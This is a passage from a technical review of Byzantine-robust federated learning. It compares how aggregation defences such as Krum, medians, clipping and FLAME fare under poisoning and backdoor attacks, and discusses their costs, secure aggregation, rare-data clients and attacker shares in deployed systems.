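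All 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, took part in every round. Their data was either evenly mixed or strongly skewed by a Dirichlet split (α = 0.1), and they sent either single gradients or the result of 50 local steps.

Some aggregation rules failed even without an attacker. On skewed CIFAR-10 with single gradients, plain averaging reached 81.2% accuracy and the trimmed mean 81.0%, but the geometric median reached only 17.1%, and Krum and the coordinate-wise median stayed at chance level, 10%. Local training lowered the accuracy of plain averaging to 63.4% and raised that of the coordinate-wise median to 57.6%.

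No rule was reliable on skewed CIFAR-10 when attackers were present. The highest worst-case accuracy was 24.3%, for ClippedClustering with local training. On evenly mixed data, also with local training, ClippedClustering had the highest accuracy in four of six attack settings, but its worst-case accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 65.0% for the coordinate-wise median.

With these attacks, Li and colleagues varied the number of attackers only on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data with local training. One attacker among 20 lowered the accuracy of Krum and the geometric median by about ten points under a mild attack, while centered clipping was vulnerable to a single client that sent very large values. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean withstood more attackers. The result for centered clipping may be weak evidence about the rule itself, because its clipping radius was probably too wide for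 it to behave differently from an average. In most of the MNIST runs, its accuracy was within a few hundredths of a point of the plain mean's.

### Seventeen defences under fifteen attacks

The largest comparison of this kind is *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who proposed no defence of their own. They tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with data either evenly mixed or given a Dirichlet split of α = 0.5, and with either single gradients or local training, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

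The table shows average accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 over the eight attacks that manipulate updates directly, when clients send single gradients. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the updates furthest along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. SignGuard counts the positive and negative entries in each update.

| Defence | Evenly mixed data | Skewed data |
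|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 75.4 | 69.3 |
| DnC | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.7 |
| SignGuard | 71.8 | 44.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Geometric median | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Krum | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Norm clipping | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| Plain mean | 57.4 | 51.1 |

Norm clipping rose from joint ninth among the defences to second when the data were skewed, and DnC fell from second to seventh. The plain mean beat only two of the 16 defences that produced a result on evenly mixed data, but it beat eight of them on skewed data. (FoolsGold produced no result on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not carry over.)

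Local training removed much of this reversal on CIFAR-10, where DnC then lost only about one point to skew and Multi-Krum about two. It was not enough on MNIST, where DnC still fell from 97.6% to 74.5% and Krum from 72.0% to 45.8%.

FLTrust's lead depends on a clean dataset on the server, which most of the other defences lack. Zhang and colleagues gave it data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the best case for this defence.

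Bucketing came last or nearly last throughout, although Karimireddy and colleagues had reported better results for it. This may be because the benchmark paired bucketing with Krum, whereas they got their best results with other rules and with client momentum. Krum after bucketing also requires 2f + 2 < n/s, where s is the bucket size, so with 20 clients in buckets of two it can tolerate at most three attackers.

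Zhang and colleagues conclude that when clients have different data, the field has almost no robust defence against manipulated updates or poisoned data. This is discouraging, since α = 0.5 is a fairly mild split.

### How one attack can reverse the order

Li and colleagues tested inner-product manipulation at two strengths, with attackers sending the honest average multiplied by either −0.5 or −100. On evenly mixed MNIST data with single gradients, plain averaging fell from 96.2% accuracy under the weak attack to 10.3% under the strong one, while the geometric median rose from 77.1% to 96.0%.

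With 15 honest clients and five attackers, the weak attack shortens the plain mean to 62.5% of the honest average, while the strong attack reverses its direction and makes it about 24 times as long as the honest average. The geometric median is instead more vulnerable to the weak attack. A researcher who tested only one attack strength could therefore recommend either rule in good faith, depending on which strength they chose.

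The most damaging attack also depends on the data. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, reversing the sign of the updates was the most damaging attack on evenly mixed MNIST data with single gradients, with an average accuracy of 51.5% across all defences. MinSum, which keeps malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other, left 87.9%. On skewed data, MinSum was the most damaging, at 26.0%, because honest updates lie further apart and malicious ones can differ more from them without standing out.

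Attacks with the same name are not always equivalent. Li and colleagues found that ALIE did almost no harm on MNIST but defeated nearly every rule on CIFAR-10 with single gradients. Zhang and colleagues found it strong on MNIST and weak on CIFAR-10. They attributed this weakness to the standard formula for the attack's strength, which gave values too small for CIFAR-10. A claim that a defence withstands ALIE therefore means little unless the paper also reports the attack's strength and shows that the attack harmed an undefended model.

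### Attackers who can only corrupt labels

The standard threat model lets Byzantine clients send anything. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider a much weaker attacker, where any share of a poisoned client's labels may be wrong but the client otherwise follows the protocol. Their example is an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' email while some users deliberately mark spam as legitimate.

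Their argument compares two distances. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's true gradient and the honest average, and let ξ be the largest such distance for an honest client. If a fraction δ of clients is poisoned, the plain mean of the true gradients is

(1 − δ) · (honest average) + δ · (poisoned average)

so it misses the honest average by at most δA.

A robust rule's error is at most rξ, where r depends on the rule. Peng and colleagues prove that r is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. This lower bound is always larger than δ. If a tenth of the clients are poisoned, r is at least 0.125, so the plain mean has a better guarantee than any robust rule when A is less than 1.25ξ.

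If a client can send anything, A has no limit and the argument fails. If it can only change labels, A is limited, at least for softmax regression, a simple classifier. For each class, the gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label's value of 0 or 1. That gap is never more than 1, so a wrong label can change the gradient's direction but cannot make it arbitrarily long. An honest client whose examples all belong to one class can have a gradient just as far from the average. When each honest client holds a different class, A and ξ are of the same order.

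For neural networks, Peng and colleagues measured the two distances, A and ξ, instead of proving a bound. During training, A stayed limited, and ξ came close to A when each client held data from only one class.

They also prove a lower bound. No algorithm that ignores which clients are poisoned can guarantee an average squared gradient below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The plain mean reaches this order when A is no larger than the order of ξ, whatever the fraction of poisoned clients. No other such method can then guarantee an error of a lower order, but an error of order δ²A² is still large if most clients are poisoned.

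The ranking of the robust rules also depends on δ. Up to constants, the error bound is δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean and δξ² for centered clipping. The trimmed mean has the lower bound when fewer than a quarter of clients are poisoned, and centered clipping has the lower bound when more are.

The constants are large, though. The full bound for the trimmed mean contains a factor equal to the number of honest clients, provided the model has at least that many weights. With nine honest clients, one poisoned client and A = ξ, the trimmed mean's bound is about 127 times as large as the plain mean's. These bounds are guarantees rather than measured errors, and the experiments showed no gap close to that size.

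The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned. In softmax regression on evenly mixed MNIST data, the plain mean did visibly worse than the robust rules. On a mild Dirichlet split (α = 1), two defences that discard outlying gradients, FABA and LFighter, did best. The plain mean came first only when each client held a single class. It also came first in that setting with small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the trimmed mean failed. When Peng and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter for the MNIST network, the plain mean did better than the robust rules at 0.01, and at 0.03 if the poisoned client changed no more than 80% of its labels.

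One class per client is an extreme test. With ten classes and ten clients, only the poisoned client had its digit, so no client had correct labels for that digit and no rule could have learned to recognise it. Rules could still lose more classes by discarding honest clients, which averaging avoids.

The results of Li and colleagues support the claim only in part. Under label-flipping on skewed CIFAR-10 with single gradients, plain averaging had the highest accuracy, 68.0%, while Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10%. On skewed MNIST, however, plain averaging reached 79.5%, less than Krum (82.1%) and ClippedClustering (85.3%).

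The theorem also concerns average error, not the specific mistake an attacker may want. In the MNIST test by Fung and colleagues, each honest client held images of only one digit, the sort of data that favours the mean, yet two fake clients made an undefended model misread nearly all 1s as 7s.

### Label poisoning without a server

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, or agent, trains its own model, exchanges it with its neighbours in a network and combines the models it receives. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the earlier argument to this setting in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*.

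A robust rule now has to work within each neighbourhood, where the proportion of poisoned agents may be much higher than in the whole network. Suppose one agent in ten is poisoned, and an honest agent has two neighbours, one of them poisoned. The honest agent combines its own model with its neighbours' two, so a third of the models it combines are poisoned. The bound for FABA has 1 − 3δ in its denominator, where δ is now the local rate. Here the denominator is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

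The weighted mean avoids this problem because its weights are balanced. The weights each agent applies add up to one, and so do the weights that all agents, including itself, give to its model. Over many exchanges, every agent therefore has the same influence on the network's average, so the error depends on the overall share of poisoned agents but not on their positions in the network.

Peng and colleagues find that when agents' data differ enough, the weighted mean can outperform robust aggregation rules in three situations. In the first, the overall share of poisoned agents is smaller than the largest local share. In the second, the honest agents would be cut off from one another without the poisoned ones. If the only path between two honest groups runs through a poisoned agent, a rule that ignores that agent also stops the groups from learning each other's classes. In the third, the network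 of honest agents is sparse and the local share of poisoned agents is high.

They illustrate this with ten agents, one of them poisoned, each with one MNIST digit. The weighted mean remained robust on both networks tested. On one, a fan-shaped network, five robust rules lost a good deal of accuracy and did worse than the weighted mean. However, the case for plain averaging depends on the poisoned agents following the protocol. If one of them sends an arbitrary model, the weighted mean lets it through just as a server's average would.

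### Attackers who know the defence

At the other extreme are attackers who know which defence they face and adapt to it. Published defences lose much of their margin against them. Unlike most researchers, Li and colleagues designed an attack against their own defence, ClippedClustering. It had kept at least 81% accuracy against the standard attacks with a quarter of the clients Byzantine and local training on skewed MNIST data. Under the adapted attack, again with local training on skewed data, models failed to converge once more than 15% of the clients were Byzantine. With single gradients instead of local training, still on skewed data, 15% was enough to make training diverge.

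The rule tolerated more attackers when the data was evenly mixed. With single gradients, it withstood 15% adaptive attackers with little loss, and the MNIST model with local training converged at every attacker fraction tested.

Zhang and colleagues likewise found that an attack aimed at Krum was among the strongest overall, on both evenly mixed and skewed data, and that it also harmed other defences. But the simplest attacks did as much damage on average. Defences designed only to detect subtle outliers sometimes let through large, crude changes, so a test needs both simple attacks and attacks aimed at a particular defence.

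*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with ten aggregation rules and four ways of processing updates beforehand, including bucketing and nearest neighbour mixing. For two of the standard attacks, the library can adjust the attack's strength in each round to suit the rule under test. Only the strength adapts, so a defence can pass this test and still fail against other attacks. In the paper's example, with ten honest clients and two attackers on very skewed data, the trimmed mean (with clipping and mixing) did well under the tuned version of ALIE but badly under two other attacks.

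### Backdoors behind good accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a backdoor attack has worked. Zhang and colleagues also measured the attack success rate, the share of poisoned test examples that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Under BadNets, a simple backdoor attack, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over all the defences was 69.7%, compared with 71.2% without an attack, but the attack success rate was 74.2%.

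The most accurate defences often did not stop the attacks. On MNIST, across seven targeted attacks, six of them backdoors, the geometric median had an accuracy of 94.8% and an attack success rate of 62.5%. Bulyan was less accurate, at 87.5%, but its attack success rate was 27.8%. FLTrust and FLAME had the lowest success rates, 18.8% and 22.2%, with accuracies of about 94% and 95%. Norm clipping worked well against attacks on accuracy but hardly helped against these targeted attacks, which had a success rate of 75.6%, about the same as with the plain mean.

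Most of the successful defences did worse when clients held different data. With single gradients on MNIST, the attack success rate rose from 11.7% to 39.0% against Krum and from 10.0% to 54.9% against SignGuard. It fell from 58.4% to 21.7% against FoolsGold, as expected, because FoolsGold assumes that honest clients differ. But accuracy with FoolsGold on the skewed data was only 62.4%, so it was hardly a usable defence.

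Developers of rival methods report worse figures for some of these rules. *SoK* recommends Krum and Multi-Krum when poisoned data are a concern, but in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), which proposes hardware-based checks on clients, Krum and Bulyan failed to reduce the success of backdoors even on evenly mixed data. The benchmark is more neutral, but its averages combine effective and weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, one of the seven attacks succeeded only 5.1% of the time on average.

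### What a fair comparison needs

The benchmark papers agree that a comparison should run every defence in the same software, on the same data splits, under several attacks and at several levels of heterogeneity. It should also include plain averaging and a run without attackers. Without these baselines, readers cannot separate the protection a rule gives from the accuracy it loses because honest clients differ. The comparison should test both single gradients and local training, because the ranking of the defences can change between the two.

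They differ on how to combine the results. Zhang and colleagues average accuracy over attacks, which can hide a severe failure. A defence with 95% accuracy under seven attacks and 10% under the eighth averages 84%, but an attacker would choose the eighth. González and colleagues instead report the lowest accuracy across the attacks, because rules often do well against the threat they were built for and badly against others. However, like the MNIST scores of Allouah and colleagues, their figure uses the highest accuracy reached during each run.

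In *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a defence of that name, the other rules often did no better than chance in their worst case on skewed CIFAR-10 with three attackers among ten clients. Client momentum and local training both helped on evenly mixed data when combined with nearest neighbour mixing, but neither helped consistently on the skewed data.

Evaluations need other measures besides accuracy, most importantly the attack success rate. Loss is also useful. In one MNIST run by Li and colleagues, the loss grew without apparent limit while accuracy stayed at 92%, because the attack distorted the model's probabilities but rarely changed which class had the highest probability.

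All of these benchmarks rely mostly on artificial differences between clients in the mix of labels. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have done much less work on clients whose inputs differ in kind or quality. In their benchmark and that of Li and colleagues, every client also takes part in every round. Li and colleagues chose this to rule out rounds with a Byzantine majority, which none of the rules they tested is designed to handle.

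## What the defences cost and require

Besides accuracy, anyone choosing a defence has to consider how much computing and memory it takes, what information the server needs in advance, and how much access the server needs to each client's update. For example, if 100 clients train a model with 100 million parameters, each update is 400 MB in 32-bit numbers and a full round of updates is 40 GB.

### Computation

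With n clients and d parameters, the plain mean takes about nd additions, or 10 billion in this example. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the work also grows in proportion to n for the coordinate-wise median and for each step of the geometric median. Krum's work grows with n² because it compares every pair of updates. The table gives approximate operation counts for the example based on these growth rates, with f = 20 for methods that need a value of f.

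| Method | Growth | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, or bucketing before the rule | nd | 10 billion |
| Centered clipping, one step | nd | 50 billion |
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, by sorting | nd log n | 66 billion |
| Geometric median, ten steps | nd per step | 500 billion |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | n²d | 1.5 trillion |
| Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM) before the rule | n²d | 2.3 trillion |

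The figure for Krum comes from a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per parameter for each of the 4,950 pairs of clients. Training a dense network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, so one client does about as much work when it trains on 2,500 examples. A processor that performs a trillion operations a second would compute the distances in 1.5 seconds, whereas receiving 40 GB over a 10-gigabit connection takes at least 32 seconds, whichever aggregation rule the server uses.

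The difference in computation matters more in larger systems. With 1,000 clients, computing the pairwise distances takes 150 trillion operations, while a clipping step takes 0.5 trillion. Bucketing reduces Krum's computation, since buckets of two leave half as many vectors to compare and a quarter as many pairs. NNM adds computation to rules that otherwise need little, because it needs all the pairwise distances even if the rule that follows does not.

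Some methods that look for the directions in which updates vary most need far more computation. Karimireddy and colleagues call earlier spectral methods infeasible for large models because the number of operations grows at least as fast as d², which is 10 quadrillion here. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of min(d, n)·n²d for Data and Diggavi's method, which is 100 trillion operations here, or 67 times as many as Krum needs.

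### Memory

A server that computes a plain mean can add each update to a running total and discard it. One step of centered clipping works the same way, because the server knows the reference point before any updates arrive. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a single step can also run asynchronously. The median and Krum need all 40 GB of updates, although the server can keep them on disk and process a slice of the parameters at a time.

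Methods that use history need extra storage between rounds. The next table shows how much they need for the same example, not counting the model itself. The Byrd-SAGA figure is based on 1,000 training examples per client, because the method stores a gradient for each one.

| Method | On each client | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | – | – |
| Server momentum | – | 0.4 GB |
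| Client momentum with centered clipping | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |
| SpectralKrum, last 50 aggregates | – | 20 GB |
| FoolsGold, one sum per client | – | 40 GB |
| SafeguardSGD, two sums per client | – | 80 GB |
| Byrd-SAGA | 400 GB | – |

For methods that keep a record of each client, storage grows with the number of registered clients, not just those in the current round, so SafeguardSGD would need 800 TB for a million phones. FoolsGold needs much less storage if it tracks only the output layer. Client momentum has each client store its own record, but 400 MB is a lot for a phone to keep for one model.

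### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum, the trimmed mean and NNM all need a value for f, the number of Byzantine clients, which a server rarely knows. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the server's estimate f̂ is wrong.

Underestimating the number of attackers can remove the protection altogether. If seven clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, the trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 returns 1.1. With f̂ = 1 it drops only one of the 10s and returns 2.86. If the two attackers each sent a million instead, it would return about 200,000. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge even on problems with no poor local minima.

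An estimate that is too high makes the rule discard honest clients. Suppose all 16 clients are honest, 12 of them send 0 and four send 1. By the same argument that gave the minimum κ earlier, a rule designed for f̂ = 4 must return 0, although the honest mean is 0.25. The squared error is one third of the variance. Chen and colleagues prove that in general the robustness coefficient satisfies

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

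which is 4/12 in this case and 7/9 if the server assumes seven attackers. The same factor multiplies G² in the error that remains after training.

Krum after NNM provably achieves a κ of the right order, but the proved value is 84 times the minimum, and the convergence bound multiplies κG² by another 90. Like the earlier bounds, these are too loose to predict the size of the error.

The medians do not need an estimate of the number of attackers, but tolerating any minority still raises their κ. With 16 honest clients, the coordinate-wise median has a κ of 7/9, the same as the minimum for a rule that assumes seven attackers.

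Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a trimmed mean. They divided the data among 16 clients with Dirichlet splits, and the Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Actual f | Assumed f̂ | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
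| 4 | 3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

With four attackers, underestimating their number by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by one never lowered accuracy by more than five. Trimming too few values probably let noise into the average, as in the FedTether experiment. Here the noise probably affected about an eighth of the coordinates, which was evidently enough to ruin the model.

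Guessing too high is therefore safer, and Wang and colleagues recommended assuming the largest number of attackers a rule can tolerate. The table shows that when there are no attackers, following this advice loses only two to four points on the milder splits, but 22 points when clients' data differ strongly.

On the most skewed data with f̂ = 4, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none, probably because the attackers' extreme values made up half of the values the rule trimmed. The server then averaged eight of the 12 honest values in each coordinate, compared with eight of 16 when every client was honest.

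### When only some clients take part

In a system with many phones, the server samples a small share of the clients in each round. If it samples 1%, a given client participates about once every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, that client's momentum then averages gradients spread over roughly 1,000 rounds, most of them computed on models that are badly out of date.

After 100 rounds, 37% of clients have never taken part and so have no gradient history. A filter that needs 1,600 gradients from a client to detect a small bias would need about 160,000 rounds to collect them.

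The risk of sampling a Byzantine majority, mentioned earlier, depends on the size of the sample. If f of n clients are Byzantine and the server picks m at random, the probability of getting exactly j attackers follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(j) = C(f, j) · C(n − f, m − j) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 attackers among 100 clients and a sample of ten, the probability of exactly five attackers is 2.2%. Adding the probabilities for six to ten gives 2.5%, so in about one round in 40 at least half of the sample is Byzantine and no robust rule gives a guarantee. This is almost certain to happen at some point in 1,000 rounds. With a sample of 20, the chance over 1,000 rounds falls to 48%, and with a sample of 40 it is less than one in a million.

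Allouah and colleagues give a condition that works for any number of clients. Suppose the server samples m clients and uses a rule that tolerates k Byzantine ones, where k/m is above f/n but below one half. With probability at least p, no round out of T contains more than k attackers if

m ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(k/m, f/n)

Here D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart the proportions a and b are. For 1,000 rounds and a probability of 99%, the server can sample 25 clients if 10% are Byzantine, 55 if 20% are, and about 575 if 40% are. These sample sizes don't depend on the total number of clients, so the condition is practical for very large systems.

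The smallest permitted sample is a poor choice, however. When 20% of clients are Byzantine, a sample of 55 requires a rule that tolerates 27 attackers. No such rule can have a κ below 27, compared with 0.33 if every client takes part. A sample of 200 requires tolerating 70 attackers and lowers the minimum κ to 1.17, while a sample of 1,000 requires tolerating 263 and lowers it to 0.55. Allouah and colleagues prove that the benefit of larger samples levels off this way, and they point out that this does not happen in federated learning without attackers.

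Malinovsky and colleagues clip gradient differences to limit the harm from a bad sample, even one with a Byzantine majority. Allouah and colleagues object that this method still needs every client to take part with some probability p in each round, and that its remaining error is of order G²/p. If clients hold 500 examples each and p is set to 1/500 to save computation, this error is of order 500G².

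The other alternative, from Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada's *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), is for the server to combine new momentum vectors from the sampled clients with the last vectors it received from the others. Once every client has taken part, the rule always aggregates vectors from the whole population, so an unlucky sample cannot give the attackers a majority. The server must store a vector for every client, which takes 40 GB in the running example. If it samples 1% of clients per round, the stored vectors are about 100 rounds old on average.

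### Local steps in place of history

Local training can reduce noise even if a client takes part only once. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, each honest client takes K steps before it reports to the server, and the error that attackers can cause is of order

(k/m) · (σ²/K + G²)

The noise term is divided by K because the update is approximately an average of K gradients. If σ² is 100 times G², increasing K from 1 to 100 reduces the bracket from 101G² to 2G². Further steps can at most halve it, because the G² term does not depend on K.

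The result requires a learning rate small enough to keep each client's model close to the shared one. With larger steps, client drift makes the updates less alike, which may explain why Hsu and colleagues found that long local training increased the variance of the updates. An earlier bound by Data and Diggavi also grew with K instead of shrinking. Many small steps are still a plausible substitute for momentum on a phone that takes part only once, if it has the time and battery to take them.

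### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so many systems aim to hide individual updates from the server. In a simple form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together, so the server learns only the sum.

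This also hides the individual updates that a robust rule needs. The server cannot sort their values, measure the distances between them or keep a record of each client, so it can no longer detect an update of −59 among values near 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues state that centered clipping is compatible with secure aggregation because one step is often enough. The step is a sum of clipped differences from a reference point that the server can publish in advance, so each client could clip its own difference before masking it. But a Byzantine client could skip the clipping without the server noticing, so clients would also have to prove that their vectors are short enough without revealing them. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite RiseFL, a system that verifies limits on individual updates with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

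Bucketing could provide a compromise if secure aggregation is used inside each bucket, so that the server sees only the bucket averages. Larger buckets would hide individual clients better, but a single attacker would then corrupt an average containing more honest updates.

Other systems apply the robust rule to hidden updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues list BREA and ByzSecAgg, which use multi-party computation to run rules similar to Multi-Krum, and ShieldFL, which computes cosine similarities on encrypted updates. SEAR relies on protected hardware instead.

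Cryptographic versions of these defences take a lot of computation because their running time must not reveal anything about the data. An ordinary program comparing two numbers can stop at the first digit that differs, but a private comparison has to process every digit. Finding the median of 100 values takes at least 99 comparisons, so the coordinate-wise median would need about 10 billion private comparisons per round for the example model.

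### Proving that the server followed the rule

The system by Lesaignoux and colleagues addresses a different problem by letting clients and outside auditors check that the server applied the robust rule correctly. The server still sees every update.

Each client publishes a commitment to every weight in its update, which hides the weight but prevents the client from changing it later. The server measures the cosine similarity between each update and the average of all updates, discards those below a threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did so. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this aggregation rule because proving the sorting and distance calculations in the median and Krum would take too much computation for large models.

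They estimated the running times for four sizes with a calculator for cryptographic operations.

| Clients | Parameters | Time to create the proof | Time to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These times apply to every round. An optional check that clients have formatted their updates correctly, which matters if a client might collude with the server, adds 28 minutes of verification at the largest size.

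Such delays may be acceptable for a group of hospitals that trains a small model occasionally. With 100 clients and 100 million parameters, verification would take about 2.4 hours per round if the time kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters. At 32 bytes per weight, each client would also publish 3.2 GB of commitments with its 400 MB update.

Restricting the method to operations that are easy to prove reduced accuracy only slightly in its developers' own tests. Averaged over six attacks and three datasets, the method was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging with no attack. FLAegis, their earlier, harder-to-verify method, was 1.8 points less accurate than the same baseline.

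### Honest clients with rare data

The proofs also conceal which updates the server rejected, even from the clients that sent them. This stops attackers from learning how close they are to the threshold. But the server could reject an honest hospital's updates in every round because its patients are unusual, and the hospital would not find out. One version of the method sets the threshold at the average similarity, which Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge could exclude up to half of the honest clients when there are no attackers.

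Jiang, Ma and colleagues, in *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious*, measured this kind of exclusion with other rules. They trained a small image network on MNIST with ten clients, two of them malicious. Only one honest client had any images of the digit 0. The table shows how often each method selected that client and the attackers for aggregation, in per cent. The Min-Max attack places malicious updates as far out as the distances between honest ones allow. The Fang attack simulates the server's rule to find harmful updates that will pass it.

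| Attack | Multi-Krum: rare-data client | Multi-Krum: attackers | FLAME: rare-data client | FLAME: attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALIE | 0 | 21.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Min-Max | 0 | 17.0 | 0 | 29.3 |
| Fang | 0 | 34.7 | 0 | 30.1 |

Neither method ever selected the client with the 0s, yet both selected attackers under three of the four attacks. In the label-flipping test, which used the same data, models trained with either method could not recognise 0s. Plain averaging included the client and learned to recognise 0s, but it had no protection against the attackers.

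The settings probably made Multi-Krum look worse. It kept five updates per round, so it had to discard at least three of the eight honest clients even if it rejected both attackers. The ALIE attack was also mild, with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, so admitting those attackers may have done little damage. But FLAME did not have to keep a fixed number of updates, and it excluded the same client every time.

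Jiang and colleagues propose letting clients vote on the models that the first filter rejects. Each client tests the rejected models on its own data, and the server restores those that win enough votes. Reinforcement learning then sets how much weight they receive. In the best version, the server selected the rare-data client 99% of the time under label-flipping and between 64% and 76% of the time under the other attacks, but the server still admitted attackers up to 15% of the time.

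An earlier voting scheme by some of the same researchers took nearly three times as long per round as Krum. The new scheme saves time by letting the votes arrive later, but every voter still has to download the rejected models. If the server rejected 50 of 100 updates in the running example, each voter would download 20 GB. Voters would also see other clients' models, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

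Voting works only if the clients that vote have test data that can show whether a model is useful. In the experiment, every client's test data included samples from a small outside dataset that covered all ten digits. Without those samples, the other clients would have had no 0s to test the rare-data client's model on, and so no basis for voting for it.

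## Evidence from deployed systems and language models

Most of the experiments described so far simulated no more than 100 clients and made between a tenth and half of them malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that deployed systems are very different. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million Android phones.

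### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it. They also estimate that a phone for such an attack costs about $25. At that price, controlling 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million, and controlling 25% would cost more than $6 billion.

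The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with a frequently updated app. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly by, for example, stealing passwords or faking ad clicks. An insider at an app company might compromise at least 10% of clients, but could probably also control the server, which the standard threat model rules out.

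These ceilings are expert judgement based on surveys of the field and discussions at a Google workshop, and nobody counted compromised phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs one of the best-known deployments. The cost argument is also strongest for criminals who want a profit, since a government could afford $2.5 million.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that production systems already keep out fake accounts. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that needs fewer resources, for systems that do not. One malicious client generates the poisoned data and gives it to fake clients, which then join the training. How realistic the low ceilings are therefore depends partly on how well an operator checks registrations.

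### Tests with thousands of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 clients on FEMNIST (handwritten characters), 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Purchase (shopping records). The server sampled 25 or 50 clients per round. The table gives the percentage accuracy of plain averaging with attackers at the proposed ceilings.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
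|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST losses are uncertain, because another part of the paper gives about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning.

With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most one point at these shares, and usually by less than one even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with norm clipping. Norm clipping takes little more computation than averaging, so Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether production systems need anything more elaborate. They also found that capping the amount of data each client may contribute made data poisoning nearly harmless.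 A data-poisoning attacker does not control the client's software, so the software can enforce the cap.

Their claim that even plain averaging is "highly robust" is harder to accept. The accuracies are the highest reached at any point in a run. Against an undefended average, the attackers scale their updates by a factor as large as 10²⁰, and the paper acknowledges that one such update stops the model from learning anything further. The reported accuracy therefore mostly reflects how far training had got before the server first sampled an attacker. With 25 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, that takes 400 rounds on average. (The CIFAR-10 run cannot have had a fixed set of attackers at exactly that share, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.)

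A real operator would have to notice the damage and restore an earlier copy of the model, possibly many times. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production rounds of up to 5,000 clients. At that size, 39% of rounds would include at least one attacker even at the 0.01% ceiling on attackers' share of clients. The experiments support using norm clipping when that share is low, but they give little support for going without a defence.

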